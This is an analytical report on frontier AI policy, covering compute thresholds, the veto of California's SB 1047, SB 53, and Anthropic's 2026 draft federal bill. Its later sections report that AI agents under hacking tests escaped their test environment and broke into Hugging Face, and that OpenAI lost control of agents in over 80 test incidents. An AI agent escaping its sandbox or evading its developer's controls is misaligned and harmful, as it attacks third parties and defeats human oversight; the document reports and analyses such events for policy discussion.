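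Clark expected further models trained with reinforcement learning to do substantially better, and wondered whether the best would reach 90% within a year or only about 70%. He was more interested in what the test implied for evaluation. Writing questions that AI models couldn't answer had once taken only a high school education, but it now took specialists, which made it harder to know where the technology was going.

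OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. Clark wrote in the newsletter that month that progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024. He was praising a competitor, although any AI company raising money benefits from the belief that progress will continue. Later evidence broadly supports him. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and checked which curve best predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

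### What a threshold on training compute leaves out

SB 1047 used training compute to decide which models were powerful enough to regulate. o1 made that harder to defend, as its AIME results show. The same model, with the same training compute, solved 11.1, 12.5 or 13.9 problems depending on how many attempts it had and how OpenAI chose among them. A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for how much computing users will later put into an answer.

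Reinforcement learning, unlike inference, is part of training, and a law can count the compute it uses. California did this in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The total does not include inference compute.

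The gap is narrower than it may seem. Anyone who wants 1,000 attempts has to pay for all of them each time, and they help only if there is a way to recognise the good one. A computer can test a program in seconds, but testing a recipe for a pathogen requires a laboratory. Inference compute also amplifies abilities gained in training, as GPT-4o's four-point gain from 64 attempts suggests, so training compute was still a useful indicator of risk.

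By the end of 2024, model size mattered less than before, even without extra thinking time. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, Understanding AI noted that it beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on important tests, just as the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten Anthropic's previous top model. Press reports said all three leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's Orion, meant to follow GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

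### Training spread over many sites

Issue 387 raised the separate problem of whether a government could see the computing at all. Prime Intellect had begun training INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on computers contributed by different organisations, including the AI companies Hugging Face and Arcee AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis. The project used DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind technique in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. This greatly reduces the traffic between them. Prime Intellect added software that let computers join or leave during the run. It also compressed the shared updates into 8-bit numbers.

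Clark pointed out that distributed training would weaken export controls as well as the monitoring of large computing centres. A country denied the newest chips could pool older ones for a frontier training run, though at a higher cost. Distributed training could also have let a developer avoid SB 1047's rule that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large clusters, by renting many clusters that were each too small to count. It would not have changed the bill's other duties, which applied to the developer wherever the chips were.

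A few months earlier, the largest runs of this kind had produced models of about 1 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1 was ten times larger, but frontier models were still at least fifty times larger than that.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The best evidence about thresholds comes from Anthropic, Clark's company. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their models' progress and go past each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement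 learning. The use of reinforcement learning that was new in o1 is now ordinary, and Kaplan describes it as the second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The tests did not all use the same settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

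Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047 as passed would not have covered them as new models, on the operations count alone. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the low count does not come from leaving out that second stage of training.

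In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and that better methods had since cut the requirement to about a third, so repeating the training would still take about 10^26. If he is right, the old threshold would have covered the most powerful models but missed many that were only slightly less powerful.

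It would soon stop covering them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. backslashN saw a danger for proposed international agreements that would let researchers publish better training methods while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. As the methods improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters too. Distributed training would make monitoring even harder.

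Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He argued that the 10^26 threshold alone had left a security incident at Hugging Face outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, but he conceded that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures.

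If progress is sixfold a year, cutting the compute threshold to a tenth offsets about 15 months of it. The cut would have achieved even less under SB 1047, because a training run of 10^25 operations would probably have cost less than the bill's fixed $100 million minimum.

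## The veto of SB 1047 and what followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In a short message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener about the danger but not the remedy. He thought the main question was whether a law should cover AI models based on the cost and computing needed to make them or on their actual risk.

### Newsom's objections and concessions

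Newsom objected to the bill on four grounds:

- A law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so.
- The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.
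- It lacked an empirical basis. Newsom wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a phrase he did not explain.
- Rules had to keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy".

He also worried about holding back innovation, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

Newsom conceded much of the case for the bill. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that California had no role in national security risks. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

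### How the message compares with Anthropic's letter

Five weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024) had written to Newsom about the same questions.

| Question | Newsom, 29 September | Anthropic, 21 August |
|---|---|---|
| Should the state act before a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes, since serious misuse might be possible within one to three years |
| May California act without Congress? | Perhaps | Yes, since Congress would probably be too slow |
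| How should the law handle rapid change? | It should keep pace with the technology | It should set incentives and procedures, and leave the details to companies for now |
| Could federal guidance help? | Yes, from the US AI Safety Institute | Yes, from the same institute |
| Is a focus on large developers good? | No, it misses dangerous small models | Yes, it largely exempts smaller companies |
| Was the amended bill good enough? | No | Probably |

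Newsom did not mention the parts of the bill that Anthropic disliked, such as the audits, the injunctions and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, so removing them would not have answered his stated objections. Anthropic also thought a law could require a safety plan before anyone knew what the best plan contained, while Newsom wanted more evidence first.

### Replies to the veto

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text.

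The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader one. Newsom had warned earlier in September of the bill's "chilling effect", and rules for small models would have affected more companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thought Newsom's stated reason was a pretence and blamed lobbying for the veto. She thought it made sense to regulate only the most expensive models, partly because start-ups could then enter the market easily.

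Whatever his motives, Newsom had a point about small models, because the bill's threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Ashwinee Panda, a commentator, called the veto message prescient on this at the time because developers were learning to distil large models, or train small models to imitate them. But the gap in coverage was a reason to lower the threshold or add a second test, and a poor reason to leave the largest models without rules.

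The objection about deployment is stronger for some harms than for others. Whether an AI system treats job applicants or patients unfairly depends heavily on where somebody uses it. The bill was about weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and Mowshowitz argued that a general-purpose model can be turned to any of these after release. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back. Mowshowitz went too far in claiming that the bill left developers "in the clear" after release, since the audits and incident reports would have continued. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of SB 1047, also disliked the alternative of rules based on use. He feared they would make ordinary businesses document everything they did with AI, as California already required of some state contractors.

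Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it, but expert support is not data. Anthropic had conceded in July that existing systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm, so the case for the bill rested on trends and early tests. A governor who refuses to wait for a catastrophe has to accept that kind of evidence. The bill would also have produced more such evidence by requiring developers to test their models and keep records that others could check.

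Mowshowitz used share prices as evidence about the bill's economic cost. On 17 September the betting site Polymarket's odds that the bill would become law fell from 46% to 20%, but the share prices of large technology companies hardly moved, either then or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to seriously damage AI development, Nvidia's shares at least should have risen. This is weak evidence about start-ups, which have no public share price, and other news affected chip companies that week.

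In October, Bailey (2024) defended the veto in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, arguing that Newsom's caution could lead to more pragmatic safety policies if the debate drew on research and built a consensus. California passed a narrower law within a year.

### Clark's post and issue 386

In a public post about the veto, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Clark wrote that the final bill was imperfect but "a promising first step". He described its core as a meaningful safety policy from each leading developer and some way of checking that the developer follows it. He considered both necessary for a large and thriving AI industry. He welcomed what he took to be Newsom's view, that many people would have to work out the rules together, and promised that Anthropic would look for a consensus the following year.

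Clark expressed no disappointment and did not criticise Newsom. He was warmer about the bill than in August, when he had stressed that Anthropic's letter was not an endorsement, but by then his praise could no longer help it pass. Mowshowitz saw Clark's courtesy towards Newsom as diplomacy, and thought it the right choice for someone in his job.

Issue 386, which Clark published eight days after the veto, does not mention it. The issue covers new video and image models, Facebook's Llama 3.2, Huawei's number format, and AlphaChip, the AI system Google uses to help design its AI chips. According to Google, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of one chip generation and 25 blocks two generations later, and its wiring went from being 3.2% shorter than human designers' to 6.2% shorter. Clark was interested in the feedback loop in which better chips train a better AlphaChip, which then designs better chips.

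The item most closely related to the bill is a link to a video in which Clark and a colleague discuss AI policy. Clark writes that one of the hardest parts of his professional life is reconciling "normal" policy with "weird" policy. Normal policy, for him, is a product safety regime that protects the public and leaves room for innovation. Weird policy starts from the possibility that a lab succeeds in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several labs. He expects that AGI would radically change the world's political economy and affect geopolitics.

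SB 1047 had the same difficulty. It applied the tools of normal product regulation, such as written plans, audits and incident reports, to models that might act on their own and kill large numbers of people. Newsom's wish to consider where a system is deployed also fits normal product regulation. Clark did not claim in the issue to have reconciled this approach with the dangers of such models.

In the issue's story, a human child accidentally kills a machine child, and the machines ask the parent how to make the human child safe, a question people once asked about machines. Unless the parent finds something to change in the child's mind, the machines will restrict where the child can go.

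### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Mowshowitz expected them to favour regulating particular uses of AI.

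The group's 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that applied it to frontier model developers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
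| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors and advisers | Yes, but narrower |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No |

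SB 53 also added a requirement that developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers face fines if they break the commitments in their own plans.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) found that late amendments had also narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

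Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was that its compute threshold and focus on large companies could give the public a false sense of security. His signing of SB 53 casts doubt on that objection, because SB 53 has the same threshold and also focuses on large companies. He more likely changed his mind because SB 53 requires much less of developers.

Anthropic's endorsement is also hard to reconcile with its earlier letter. In 2025 Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, a phrase that describes the July 2024 bill better than the one Newsom vetoed. In August 2024 Anthropic had written that the details of an SSP were up to the company and that the amendments had greatly reduced its worries about innovation.

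SB 53 gave Anthropic several things it had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline and the end of the cloud checks. But it left out liability for a developer whose poor SSP contributed to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had then called the core of its proposal. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its plan, but a company with a weak plan, the case Anthropic had warned about in August, can easily follow it. California now had one of the two things Clark had called the core of SB 1047, the safety policy, and a weaker version of the other, the check.

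Other states followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said Newsom should have gone with the original draft. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

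The attack raises a problem for Newsom's second objection. It happened during testing, so a law based only on where companies deploy their systems would not have applied, while SB 1047's duties began before training.

Whether SB 1047 would have covered this case is less clear than Wiener suggested. The bill had the same 10^26 threshold that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed for the gap. Even developers of covered models would have had to report an incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. If OpenAI's models were large enough to be covered, though, the company would have needed a way to shut them down promptly, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance from 2026.

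### Anthropic's draft bill of 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

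Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. To stop the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override SB 53 and similar state laws, and prevent state courts from suspending a model because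 of catastrophic risk.

Much of this is consistent with Anthropic's position in 2024. That July, it would let the state act before any harm occurred on only a few grounds, and imminent catastrophic risk was already one of them. In August it called the Attorney General's power to enforce all of SB 1047 through injunctions "a vector for overreach". The 2026 draft still allows court orders against dangerous models, but only for imminent catastrophic risks and with a high burden of proof.

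The draft fits less well with what Anthropic had said about adaptable rules. In 2024 the company thought detailed rules might make sense in two to three years, a window that opened in August 2026. In 2025 it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed. But Hashim points out that under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Only Congress could tighten the rules, even though Clark had recently said in Import AI 476 that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year or so.

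Anthropic had a reason to fear officials' discretion. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Requiring the government to convince a judge first protects companies from arbitrary orders of this sort. It also delays justified orders, and an imminent risk leaves little time for a detailed court case.

Anthropic promised to change its draft bill because safety advocates reacted so badly, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Hashim was highly critical of the draft but thought it handled company security and models that escape their developer's control better than the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill in Congress.

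### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that were not written for AI. They are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares.

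Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed 27, which is part of the basis for that charge.

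OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single out one company. He also said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to

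80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or people misled. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost at least $10 million for any covered model, so the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

Those orders are injunctive relief, which worried Anthropic in August 2024, and California is seeking it without SB 1047. But Bonta has to show that the testing was an unfair practice or a public nuisance, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a specific duty of care on developers of covered models. It would also have entitled the Attorney General to see OpenAI's full safety plan. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.
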